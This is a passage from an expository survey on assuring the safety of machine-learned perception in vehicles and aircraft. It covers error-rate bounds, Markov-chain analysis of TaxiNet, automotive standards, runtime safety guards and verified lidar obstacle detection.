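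Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. Salay and colleagues measured p on recorded street scenes and added a margin for sampling error.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with the 99% confidence margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
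| Chance of at least 14 misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |

Averaged over the two kinds of scene, weighted by how common each is, the chance of a hazardous sequence is at most about 1 in 10,000 per approach. The paper assumes one approach every 500 metres and arrives at a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per state of the system, with ten states a second. At a steady 40 km/h the car makes 80 approaches an hour, so the bound allows 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 125 hours. The true rate may be far lower, since the calculation assumes a stopped car at every intersection and counts every hazardous sequence as a crash, but the bound is too high to use in a safety case.

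Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the bound, although they make up only 3.5% of the data and the detector did slightly better in them. They contribute this much because a miss rate estimated from only 67 crowded frames has a wide margin of error. If the miss rate stayed at 4.5% over as many crowded frames as ordinary ones, the bound would fall by nearly 90% without any change to the detector.

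### Splitting a target from the top down

The same formulas can also convert a target for the vehicle into a target for the detector. Suppose, for illustration, that the budget for crashes into stopped cars is one per million hours. With 80 approaches an hour, the detector may produce a hazardous sequence in at most 1 approach in 80 million, a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose also that it rains during 10% of approaches, and that engineers allocate half of the budget to rain because detection is harder then.

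| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approaches | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the budget | 50% | 50% |
| Allowed chance of a hazardous sequence per approach | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Allowed miss rate per frame | 3.6% | 4.3% |

We get the third row by dividing each half of the budget by the share of approaches it has to cover, and the last row by solving the 14-out-of-55 formula for p.

The result is suspiciously lenient, because this target is about 8,000 times stricter than the bound in the paper, yet the detector only has to reduce its miss rate to around 4%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from assuming that misses are independent, which makes 14 of them in one approach extremely unlikely. Salay and colleagues point out that this assumption is reasonable for some causes and wrong for others. Raindrops may spoil one frame and not the next, but if a car's surface reflects the laser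 badly, it will do so in every frame, and a detector that can't see the car will miss it 55 times out of 55. In the illustrative budget, one invisible car in every 80 million approaches would use up the whole allowance, and measuring the average miss rate would not reveal the problem. Salay and colleagues propose separate formulas for typical and unusual cars as future work.

### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

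A sum over 55 frames is enough when the errors don't affect the sensor's next input. But on a taxiway, a wrong estimate makes the aeroplane turn, so the next image shows the taxiway from a new angle. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) model this whole loop for the TaxiNet network in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, using the same limits on the aeroplane's position and heading as in their work on weakest assumptions.

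The team replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. Boeing, which is developing the system, supplied 11,108 labelled images. The team sorted the headings into three classes and counted how often the network assigned images from each true class to each of the three classes. These counts form a confusion matrix, which developers routinely make for any classifier. Dividing each count by the total for its true class gives the probability of each estimate in that state.

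| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated turned one way | Estimated turned the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Turned one way | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Turned the other way | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

α(s, y) is the probability of estimate y when the true state is s. The controller turns each estimate into a command, and a simple model of the aeroplane gives the state that follows each command. The probability of moving from s to s′ is therefore the sum of α(s, y) over all estimates y whose commands take the aeroplane from s to s′. These probabilities define a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. For instance, an aeroplane heading straight has a 30.4% chance at each step of being steered as if it had turned.

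A probabilistic model checker called PRISM then answers the query

P=? [F off_taxiway],

which asks for the probability that the aeroplane ever leaves the taxiway. Like a proof from a perception contract, the answer takes every sequence of estimates into account. The size of the model depends on the number of possible estimates and not on the number of parameters in the network, so a much larger network would be no harder to analyse.

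The probabilities are estimates from a sample. In the table, the network never mistook a heading turned one way for one turned the other way, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. But with no such errors in 2,101 images, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%, at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also used FACT, a tool that calculates a confidence interval for the final probability from the counts instead of the percentages. With few images the interval is wide, which shows engineers that they need more.

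The interval accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for an unrepresentative sample. The analysis assumes that the images are independent draws from the conditions the aeroplane will meet, and that those conditions don't change. The chain also draws each error independently of the previous one, whereas a real camera sees the same shadow in consecutive images. The team treated position and heading errors as independent to keep the model small, although a single matrix covering both would avoid this assumption.

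The study also added a check on each image, using rules extracted from the network that indicate when its output is likely to be right. About 82% of the images passed. If an image fails, the system takes another, stopping after a set number of failures in a row. Engineers can include the check in the chain by making a second confusion matrix from the images that pass.

### Matrices for distance and light

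A single confusion matrix treats all errors of one type alike. But failing to detect a pedestrian 60 m from the car may not matter, while it could be fatal at 10 m, and detectors usually do better at short range. Mitra and colleagues describe two refinements from Badithela and colleagues' study of a car and a pedestrian in an urban setting. One is a separate confusion matrix for each range of distances. The Markov chain uses the matrix for the car's current distance, so error rates change as the car approaches.

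The other refinement labels the matrix with propositions the controller relies on, such as "there is a pedestrian ahead", instead of individual objects. If two people are crossing together and the detector finds only one, counting object by object gives a miss, but the proposition is still true and the car still stops. The detection rates that Incer and colleagues derived for a car at a crosswalk are requirements on a matrix of this type.

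Lighting can matter as much as distance. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. The team built a Markov chain for each lighting condition and defined a scenario as 20 steps in one chain.

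To analyse a long run, they summarise each scenario once and then combine the summaries. A summary consists of a vector b, which gives the probability of an error from each starting state, and a matrix A, which gives the probabilities of ending in each of the safe states. For two scenarios in a row, the error probabilities are

b₁ + A₁b₂,

since the system either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. In the paper's small example there are two safe states, with error probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. A system that starts in the first state ends there with probability 0.6 and in the second with probability 0.2. Its chance of failing in two rounds is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

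For the aeroplane, the team calculated the worst-case probability of an error over two scenarios, assuming at least a 90% chance that it started on the centre line, heading straight.

| Light | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

Engineers would get the pooled figure from a single confusion matrix. It is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark one.

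Nobody knows in advance how the light will change during a run, so Watson and colleagues also proved a rule for any order of conditions. If some property of the starting distribution guarantees an error probability of at most ε in every scenario, and still holds after a scenario without error, then the probability of an error in k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With bright and dark scenarios in any order, the smallest ε they reported was 0.306, which gives a bound of 84% after five scenarios. The rule is more useful for a component that is nearly perfect in some setting. In a simplified model of a small racing car, the team proved an error probability of zero for straight track of any length. The worst case was 0.338 for four consecutive left turns and 0.069 for four consecutive right turns.

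Watson and colleagues warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because the models are coarse. The comparisons are more informative, and a designer could conclude from them that the racing car might be ready for a clockwise circuit but not an anticlockwise one.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262 mostly concerns faults, such as a broken chip or a programming error, but a detector can run exactly as built and still miss a pedestrian. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning et al., 2023) cites the standard for the point that a correct design and implementation don't guarantee safety when the function also depends on training data.

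ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, explains its requirements through an example published by the British standards body BSI. Developers must trace each safety requirement for the component either to a requirement from the surrounding system or to a known cause of failure. They must manage the data sets through a defined life cycle, give every test a pass or fail criterion, and build a safety argument from the results. If the component meets its requirements for only some inputs, they must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. ISO 26262 still applies to hardware faults and ordinary software errors.

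The example is a detector for stop signs. Engineers start with the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that they consider acceptable and the number of signs the car will pass. From these, the frame rate and the braking distance, they derive three requirements:

- The detector must find stop signs on the car's route in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m.
- The probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none must be below 1% per frame.
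- It must place signs within 1.2 m of their true position.

These error-rate limits make sense only together with the rest of the system. At ten frames a second, a 1% rate of false reports would produce six phantom stop signs a minute, so the decision software has to wait until several frames agree before braking.

Developers then translate all three requirements into a single requirement that the network reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed detections, false detections and how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones. It is convenient for choosing between models, but a very good result on one measure can offset a poor result on another. Hawkins therefore requires a separate justification that 0.90 is enough to satisfy the three original limits.

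The network must reach that score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage. The training images came from German roads and contained too little heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic images. People who had not worked on the model prepared the verification data, including difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. In the example, the chosen model keeps its score up to a haze level of 0.5. If the vehicle must drive in thicker fog than the network can handle, the developers can improve the network, add other safeguards, or ask for a requirement that keeps the vehicle out of such fog.

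The steps follow AMLAS, a method from researchers at the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out its six stages, which cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For each stage, AMLAS provides a template argument with blanks for the claims, assumptions and evidence, and the completed templates form the component's safety case. A problem at one stage can send developers back to an earlier one. For example, if verification reveals a condition in which the network fails, they may have to change the robustness requirement and collect more data.

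AMLAS helps reviewers find the weak point in a safety argument. It doesn't make the argument strong, because engineers still have to decide how many missed stop signs are acceptable and whether the images are representative.

### Tracing a target down to a lane detector

The stop-sign example gives its three limits without the full calculation behind them. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to show the whole derivation for a system that keeps a car in the centre of a motorway lane. They start from the requirement that the probability of the car leaving its safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive that the estimate of the car's sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

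For the network that finds lane markings, the chain ends in ordinary test scores:

- accuracy of at least 0.889
- recall (the share of real markings that it finds) above 0.910
- precision (the share of its reports that are real markings) above 0.995

The figures 10⁻⁸ and 0.910 are compatible because, as with the stopped car, a single missed frame does no harm and only a long run of errors is dangerous.

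Some steps in the argument are weaker than others. To allow for errors that persist from frame to frame, the team used a model in which the risk grows with each frame, which gave a minimum accuracy of 0.973. They then lowered this to 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors, after considering validation results and safeguards elsewhere in the design. They left the full derivation to later work. Another requirement limits the mean squared error of the detected lane position to "0.66 m". Mean squared error should be in square metres, and a value of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 m, which is above the 0.66 m limit the requirement should enforce.

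A reviewer can see both problems because the paper states where each number comes from. If a developer had started from a recall of 0.910 because other detectors achieve it, a reviewer would have had nothing to check.

### Certifying a driverless freight train

Peleska and colleagues propose to keep the learned part of a train as small as possible. Unlike driverless metros such as Paris's Line 14, which run on closed tracks, a freight train on an open line may meet a fallen tree or a car on a level crossing, so without a driver it needs a system that detects obstacles. In their design, conventional software calculates the braking distance and controls the brakes, and the existing signalling system keeps other trains away. Engineers can certify these parts under the European railway standards. Those standards don't cover obstacle detection and a few other perception functions, for which Peleska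 and colleagues would use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

The hazard is that the detector signals "no obstacle" when there is one. Peleska and colleagues consider a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour tolerable for freight, because a collision endangers fewer people than it would on a passenger train. They exclude dangerous goods from this reasoning. They limit the proposal to 120 km/h, because nobody had published reliability figures for camera-based obstacle detection on faster trains.

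No single detector is good enough, so the design combines several. Each module has two channels that work differently, for example a neural network and conventional image processing. If only one channel reports an obstacle and the disagreement persists, the module signals a failure and the train slows down or stops. The dangerous case is both channels missing the same obstacle. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is the product of their error rates. Peleska and colleagues calculate that three such modules, which all have to agree before the train proceeds, would meet the target even with cameras alone. They conclude that a slow freight train with this design is already certifiable.

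The argument again depends on the channels' errors being independent. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both channels miss one in a million. But if one obstacle in 10,000 is so hard to see that it defeats both channels, the joint rate is about 100 times higher. Peleska and colleagues therefore include a statistical test of independence in their method. They want the channels to recognise the same object from different features, such as a vehicle's wheels in one and its radiator grille in the other. This makes it less likely that both channels fail together, though snow on a vehicle might hide both features.

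The proposal comes from a German aviation project led by Airbus. The team hopes to apply the method to aircraft that taxi, take off and land automatically, but turned to trains because the available specifications and data for aircraft were insufficient. Trains are also easier than cars, because a train that brakes for a nonexistent obstacle is only delayed, whereas a car may be hit from behind.

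### When an average hides a systematic failure

The main objection to error-rate targets is that a detector can have a good average and still always fail in some condition or for some group of people. Suppose that one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair and that the detector never recognises a wheelchair user. Its overall miss rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, which most test reports would not show. The limit for stop signs has the same weakness if engineers apply it to all frames together. A detector that misses one sign in 20 completely can score 95%, the same as one that misses one frame in 20 of every sign, but only the first will let the car drive through a junction without stopping.

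Defenders reply that engineers should set a target for each condition and group. Salay and colleagues already do this with their perception conditions, and the TaxiNet figures for bright and dark light show how much it can reveal. Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the operational design domain into partial domains, such as a sunny motorway and a rainy one, and attach requirements to each. They continue until the partial domains together cover everything that affects the network, and they record the factors they leave out, such as air temperature, so that others can challenge the choice.

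This reply is right, but testing each combination of conditions separately requires a lot of data. The stop-sign example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The original data set had about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 per kind, which is less than one image per combination. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in one combination is below 1%, engineers need about 300 independent images with no misses. For all the combinations, they would need more than 500,000 images of stop signs. Some combinations never occur and engineers can merge others, but the miss rate for a merged group is again an average. Vehicles also need miss rates far below 1%, and it is unclear whether anyone can demonstrate those.

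Per-condition targets also help only with conditions that somebody has thought of. A car that reflects laser light badly will be counted as "ordinary" until someone notices the problem.

Shahbeigi and colleagues sensibly hold that probabilistic guarantees alone can't deal with systematic failures, because a failure that a particular input always triggers has a probability of 1 whenever that input occurs. Developers must eliminate such failures, and if they find a reproducible one during validation, they must repeat the safety process. So even on this view, some behaviour remains forbidden outright. An error rate is a suitable requirement for errors that come and go from frame to frame, but once engineers know that the detector always misses wheelchair users, they must require it to detect them.

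## The case for proving a guard instead of the perception component

A safety case for a learned detector relies on evidence about the detector itself. Robin Bloomfield, who also worked on the TIGARS notes, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International would rather build systems that stay safe whatever the learned component does. Engineers then prove properties of a simpler guard, so the lack of a specification for the network matters much less.

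### Dependability and trustworthiness

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised June 2025) base their approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* on how aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems are assured. Developers and assessors of such a system need a nearly complete understanding of how it works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or limits them, and why the implementation matches the design. Testing supports this understanding but can't replace it, because no feasible number of tests would demonstrate the low failure rates that critical systems need.

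A learned component doesn't allow that understanding, and Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method for guaranteeing that a network will do as well on new inputs as on its training examples. They therefore accept that the network may have faults and design the rest of the system to tolerate them, much as engineers already do with bought-in software of uncertain quality.

They contrast this "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which seeks assurance for the learned component itself through careful training, analysis, testing and built-in restrictions. They see merit in both and describe a spectrum between them, on which a design's place depends on how much its safety argument relies on the learned component. We can judge this by assuming that the network's output is arbitrary and checking how much of the argument still holds. At the pure dependability end,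 the whole argument still holds.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, restate the contrast as "safe use of AI" versus "safe AI". They think attention is shifting towards "safe AI" and that this is the wrong direction.

### How a guard works

Any system that acts on its surroundings needs a model of them, which Bloomfield and Rushby divide in two. The local model records what is where at the moment, such as the road layout and the positions of other vehicles. The domain model describes how these things behave, including braking, tyre friction and human reaction times. A guard uses both:

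1. It obtains a local model of the present situation.
2. It takes the action that the main system proposes and uses the domain model to predict the result.
3. It checks the prediction against the safety property.
4. If the check succeeds, it lets the action through. If not, it substitutes a fallback action, such as braking.

The check works like the weakest preconditions described earlier. If S is the set of states from which the fallback keeps the system safe, the guard should allow command u in state x only if the next state, f(x, u), is in S. A system that starts in S then stays safe, because it is still in S whenever the guard rejects a command and switches to the fallback.

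Bloomfield and Rushby's clearest example is an unmanned aircraft, flown by learned software, that is safe as long as it stays within a set portion of airspace, called a geofence. If p is the aircraft's position and A is the permitted airspace, the forbidden behaviour is leaving A, and the property is

G(p ∈ A).

A conventional navigation system supplies p, and a conventional guidance system can override the learned software and turn the aircraft back. Suppose the aircraft flies at 20 m/s directly towards a straight boundary. If it banks at 30 degrees, its turning radius is v²/(g tan 30°), where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The aircraft therefore gets 71 m closer to the boundary before it flies parallel to it. A one-second delay adds 20 m and an allowance for navigation error adds 5 m, so the guard has to take over at least 96 m from the boundary. A wind of 5 m/s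 towards the boundary would add about 33 m.

Every term in this calculation is a physical quantity that engineers can measure or limit. None describes the learned software, so developers could retrain it without affecting the proof. However, the proof depends on the assumed wind and navigation error, and it does not cover other aircraft inside the fence.

Engineers can sometimes change the task to make a guard of this kind possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track, so that it no longer has to recognise other road users. Driverless metros avoid the problem in much the same way.

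### What a guard has to control

Guards of this kind have a precedent in computer security, where a small, carefully verified kernel prevents the rest of the software from leaking data, even if an attacker wrote the rest. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, argued that the same structure, applied to safety, can guarantee the absence of certain "faults of commission", in which the system does something it should not.

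Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, sets out two conditions for such a guarantee. The kernel must control the variables that the safety property mentions, and nothing outside the kernel may be able to make the property false. The second condition is

∀α ∈ op*: P(α),

which means that the property P holds after every possible sequence α of operations, whether the kernel or other software performs them. Ammann's main property is that when two directions of traffic conflict, at least one of them has a red light. The kernel can guarantee this because it sets the colours.

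The geofence guard controls the aircraft's position less directly, through the guidance system, but well enough for a proof with a margin. A guard that has to stop a car from hitting pedestrians controls only the car, so it also has to find out where the pedestrians are.

### When the guard has to perceive

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assuredly guarded if its guards can check and enforce the critical properties without using learned components for perception or action. A geofenced aircraft is one example. In an unassuredly guarded system, which they accept is the hard case, the guard itself depends on learned components, usually for perception.

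A guard does not provide assurance for a self-driving car if it relies on the local model that the car's learned perception has built, however carefully engineers have verified the guard's logic. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the guard's model omits the pedestrian too, and the guard lets the car drive on. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several published safety checks, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules meant to keep a car out of dangerous situations. They concede again in their 2025 paper that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard may need AI too.

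One solution is to give the guard separate sensors and a task simple enough to perform without machine learning. Salay and Czarnecki propose this design and call it a "safety envelope". A programmed component meets the stronger requirement to detect every obstacle, and the learned pedestrian detector can improve the car's behaviour only within the limits set by that component.

### Detecting obstacles instead of pedestrians

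*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that engineers can prove something about such a component. The paper first argues that avoiding collisions doesn't require classification. A car avoids every obstacle exactly when it stays out of the union of the regions O₁, O₂ and so on that the obstacles occupy, whatever kind of object is in each one.

They then analyse Depth Clustering, an existing program that finds obstacles in data from a lidar (laser scanner). The scanner sends out a vertical stack of beams, and the program calculates the slope between the points that neighbouring beams hit. On flat ground the slope is 0°. The program marks an obstacle when the slope changes by more than a threshold, here 10°.

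Suppose two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle on flat ground. The slope between the last ground point and the first obstacle point is α, and the slope between the two obstacle points is 90°. The slope therefore changes by α and then by 90° − α. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, and the program must mark the obstacle. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on whether α exceeds the threshold. This analysis gives the minimum obstacle height that the program is certain to detect at each distance. Bansal and colleagues extend it to leaning obstacles, obstacles raised off the ground, sloping roads and measurement noise.

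The proof assumes that the beams return, so it doesn't apply in dust, smoke, fog or rain that blocks them, or to extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it, and at least one beam must hit the ground in front of it. With the main scanner in the data, this last condition excludes anything closer than 6.7 m, so a car would need extra sensors for short range.

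The team also ran the program on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of driving recordings. An automatic comparison passed 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to obstacles that the program had split into several boxes. They found no missed obstacles. The same objects recur from frame to frame, so this is much weaker evidence than 7,565 independent successes would be, and it doesn't cover bad weather.

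### From an obstacle to a speed limit

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds a guard around Depth Clustering. The car's ordinary driving software, which includes learned perception, stays in control most of the time. Whenever the list of objects detected by either the driving software or Depth Clustering changes, the guard looks for obstacles that Depth Clustering has found and the driving software has missed. For each one, the guard checks whether the car and the obstacle could collide before the car can stop, and brakes if they could.

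The guard also limits the car's speed. Let a be the car's maximum safe deceleration, L the longest computing delay and D the distance available for stopping. Setting the stopping distance, vL + v²/2a, equal to D and solving for v gives

v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Below this speed, the car never hits a stationary obstacle that the driving software has missed, as long as the obstacle is at least a given height and the conditions of the lidar proof hold. In the team's simulated car, a is 7.5 m/s², L is 0.01 seconds and the obstacle is 0.75 m high, like the back of a saloon car. The limit is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, which implies that D is about 21 m. This is much shorter than the simulated lidar's 100 m range because the proof can use only the distance at which detection is certain. If the brakes also took half a second to engage, the limit would fall to about 52 km/h.

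This guarantee covers missed detections and needs no definition of a pedestrian, but it is weaker than "the car never hits a pedestrian". The guard relies on the driving software to avoid any obstacle that software has detected, so a planning error can still cause a collision. A program that detects every obstacle above a minimum height may also miss someone lying in the road.

Movement is a larger problem. The argument that classes don't matter depends on knowing the regions O₁, O₂ and so on at every future moment, but a car has to predict them. A postbox and a child at the kerb may appear equally harmless in lidar data, but only the child may run into the road. The guard can allow for this by assuming that an unclassified object may accelerate as fast as anything on the road could, but the car would then have to stop for many objects that never move. Salay and Czarnecki similarly want to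 know whether something is a pedestrian because pedestrians' intentions make their paths hard to predict. The class also matters in their example of a car that must choose which of two obstacles to hit.

### Emergency braking as a guard

In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider an even simpler guard, automatic emergency braking with a basic sensor such as radar. They think engineers can give strong assurance for it within a very narrow operational design domain, which they call a micro-ODD. Their example is forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

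Such a guard leaves many hazards uncovered. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, of which forward collisions are only a part. Those accidents involved human drivers, and an automated car may fail in other ways. The braking may also be needlessly harsh, or cause a rear-end collision. The main system may also have to reject a manoeuvre it has correctly judged safe, and choose a worse one, because the first would trigger the brakes.

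Bloomfield and Rushby also give an argument on the other side. A car can get into danger in many ways, but in the last second it can do little except brake or swerve. A small set of guards might therefore be enough if engineers could show that the guards always choose the right response. Engineers would still have to show that each guard recognises when to act and, for a swerve, whether the space beside the car is free.

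### Several layers of protection

A crude guard is more tolerable if another system intervenes before it has to act, as in nuclear power stations. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, a limitation system intervenes but keeps it running. An assured shutdown system acts only if safety parameters go out of bounds. The limitation system makes shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, less frequent, and it doesn't have to guarantee safety itself.

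Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same arrangement for cars. Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. As the car gets closer, the emergency guard detects an unclassified obstruction and brakes hard. A middle layer, with its own learned perception and a simpler model, could have detected a possible hazard earlier and changed lanes.

The middle layer needs to differ from the main system, for example by using other sensors, another network or other training data. As in the freight-train design, engineers cannot simply multiply the two failure rates, because some situations are hard for every detector. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to validate full independence, so they claim only that the middle layer reduces how often the emergency guard has to act. Weak evidence can be enough for that claim, because a mistake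 in the middle layer should lead to abrupt braking, not a crash. But this holds only for hazards the emergency guard covers. If a danger comes from the side and the guard monitors only the road ahead, the car's safety again depends on learned perception.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest covering more hazards with several emergency guards, each for its own micro-ODD. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic. On a highway, a guard using a camera and conventional image processing could look further ahead and slow the car gently. The car then needs a reliable way to tell which micro-ODD it is in.

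In the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby would like perception that engineers can assure. One candidate uses the local model to predict what the sensors will report next and treats a large prediction error as a warning. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears from the camera image, the system could slow down, inferring that the vehicle is hidden by something undetected, such as a white truck against clouds. They present this as a research direction, expect assurance for the learned parts to be weak, and claim only modest confidence in the architecture as a whole.

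### When the required behaviour is not to stop

Guards can enforce some required behaviour. Ammann gives the example of a reactor whose software must issue a shutdown command within a set time after a sensor reading exceeds a threshold. The same form fits emergency braking:

G(obstacle_close → F[0,T] brake).

A guard can guarantee this because it has its own sensor and its fallback is the required action. To guarantee a different action, the guard needs a different fallback and enough information to carry it out.

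A controller for Ammann's traffic lights could satisfy the rule about conflicting directions by keeping every light red forever, but no traffic would move. Ammann says that a kernel doesn't address whether the system performs its function correctly. This limitation would be acceptable if function and safety were separate, but he also notes that an interruption of service at a junction is itself a safety concern.

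Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty. In their simulations, Bansal and colleagues record a "safe stop" when the car halts without hitting the obstacle but can't continue. They count this as meeting the safety requirement but failing the mission. That seems right on an empty road, but on a level crossing with a train approaching, the car has to drive off the tracks. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders, and a car blocking a fire engine may have to move even though staying put avoids a collision. A guard that detects only obstacles also can't make the car stop at a red light, because nothing blocks the road.

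Even the geofenced aircraft can't turn back from the boundary indefinitely, because it has to land before its battery runs out. A guard that takes over the landing has to check that the ground below is clear.

Engineers could add a fallback for each of these cases, but most of the fallbacks would require the guard to detect something new, such as a railway track, a fire engine, a red light or a person on the landing site. Ammann points out that a kernel as complex as the software it protects has little practical advantage. A guard that could supply every action required of a self-driving car would need most of the car's perception, and the reason for building a guard was that this perception had no specification.

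## Can a specification's terms be defined over sensor data?

If engineers could define "runway ahead" or "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, they could state a detector's required and forbidden behaviour as properties of the network and try to prove them. They would then depend less on contracts that avoid defining images, on measured error rates, and on guards that need their own perception.

It is easy to define a term over pixels, but a useful definition has to come from somewhere other than the detector being tested, and engineers need a way to find out where the definition is wrong. For example, "this network's score for 'pedestrian' exceeds 0.5" is a precise condition on an image, but if we used it as the specification for the same network, every answer would count as correct. Researchers have tried basing definitions on people's judgements, camera geometry, image-generating networks,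 and the internal representations of other networks.

### Changes that people tolerate

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) leaves the word "car" undefined and specifies only which changes to an image a classifier must withstand. Its rule is that a change that doesn't affect people's answers shouldn't affect the classifier's. This addresses a weakness of invariants such as "adding snow must not change the answer", where nobody had stated how much snow is too much.

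The rule needs a scale of change that works for frost, blur and noise alike. The team used VIF, a measure that estimates how much of the visual information in the original image survives in the altered one. The visual change is

Δ = 1 − VIF,

or 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image. At Δ = 1, no visual information is left.

To choose realistic alterations, the team went through a checklist of hazards in computer vision and picked eight, including frost, defocus blur and lower contrast. About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw each image for 0.2 seconds and chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. The team then sorted the images by Δ and used a statistical test to find where people's answers became significantly worse than on the originals. For frost, that happened at Δ = 0.84, so the requirement on a classifier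 is

accuracy on frosted images with Δ ≤ 0.84 ≥ accuracy on the original images.

A companion requirement compares the classifier's answers before and after the change, so, like other invariants, it needs no labels.

None of the 13 classifiers in the study met these requirements with 95% confidence, but the shortfalls varied widely. On a collection of small, blurry images, one classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed within the permitted range. With added noise, the widely used ResNet50 lost only 0.45 percentage points, less than the estimate's standard deviation of 0.61. These failures are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they first appear, because even a classifier that did exactly as well on altered images as on originals would usually fail. To pass with 95% confidence, it would have to do measurably better on the altered images.

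The requirements also don't rule out a classifier that always answers "not a car". Engineers still need a separate requirement for the original images, and they rely on people's labels for it.

Engineers can at least repeat measurements of human judgement. When Hu and colleagues recalculated people's results from random subsets containing 60% of the images, the curves didn't differ significantly. But the limits apply only to similar images and the same task. For example, the limit for frost was 0.61 on the small images instead of 0.84. The limits also depend on what the experimenters measure. When the contrast changed, people's accuracy held up to Δ = 0.77, but the consistency of their answers held only up to 0.28.

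*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 7,718 people, 14 alterations and 16 categories. None of the 21 models matched people's accuracy over the whole range from Δ = 0 to Δ = 1, and the gap was widest for blur, though newer models may have narrowed it. People coped about equally well with four kinds of noise, but most models did better with some kinds than with others. Engineers can therefore reuse the human results for similar kinds of noise but have to test the model on each kind.

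With very heavy noise, the three best models did better than people, which suggests that human tolerance may be the wrong limit for safety. If fog hides a pedestrian from people, the requirement no longer applies to the detector, but the car can still hit the pedestrian.

*VerifIoU* (2024) relies on experts instead of a crowd. Its stability property requires the detector to still find the runway and draw a tight box around it under every alteration that experts consider plausible. Engineers could question a handful of experts about their reasons more easily than thousands of anonymous raters, but those experts may share blind spots.

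VIF applies only to changes in pixel values, such as noise and blur, and not to changes of viewpoint. *Verification of Visual Controllers* (2025) points out that a slight change in the camera's angle can alter every pixel. A limit on pixel changes loose enough to allow such a shift would allow almost any image.

### A runway as two lines

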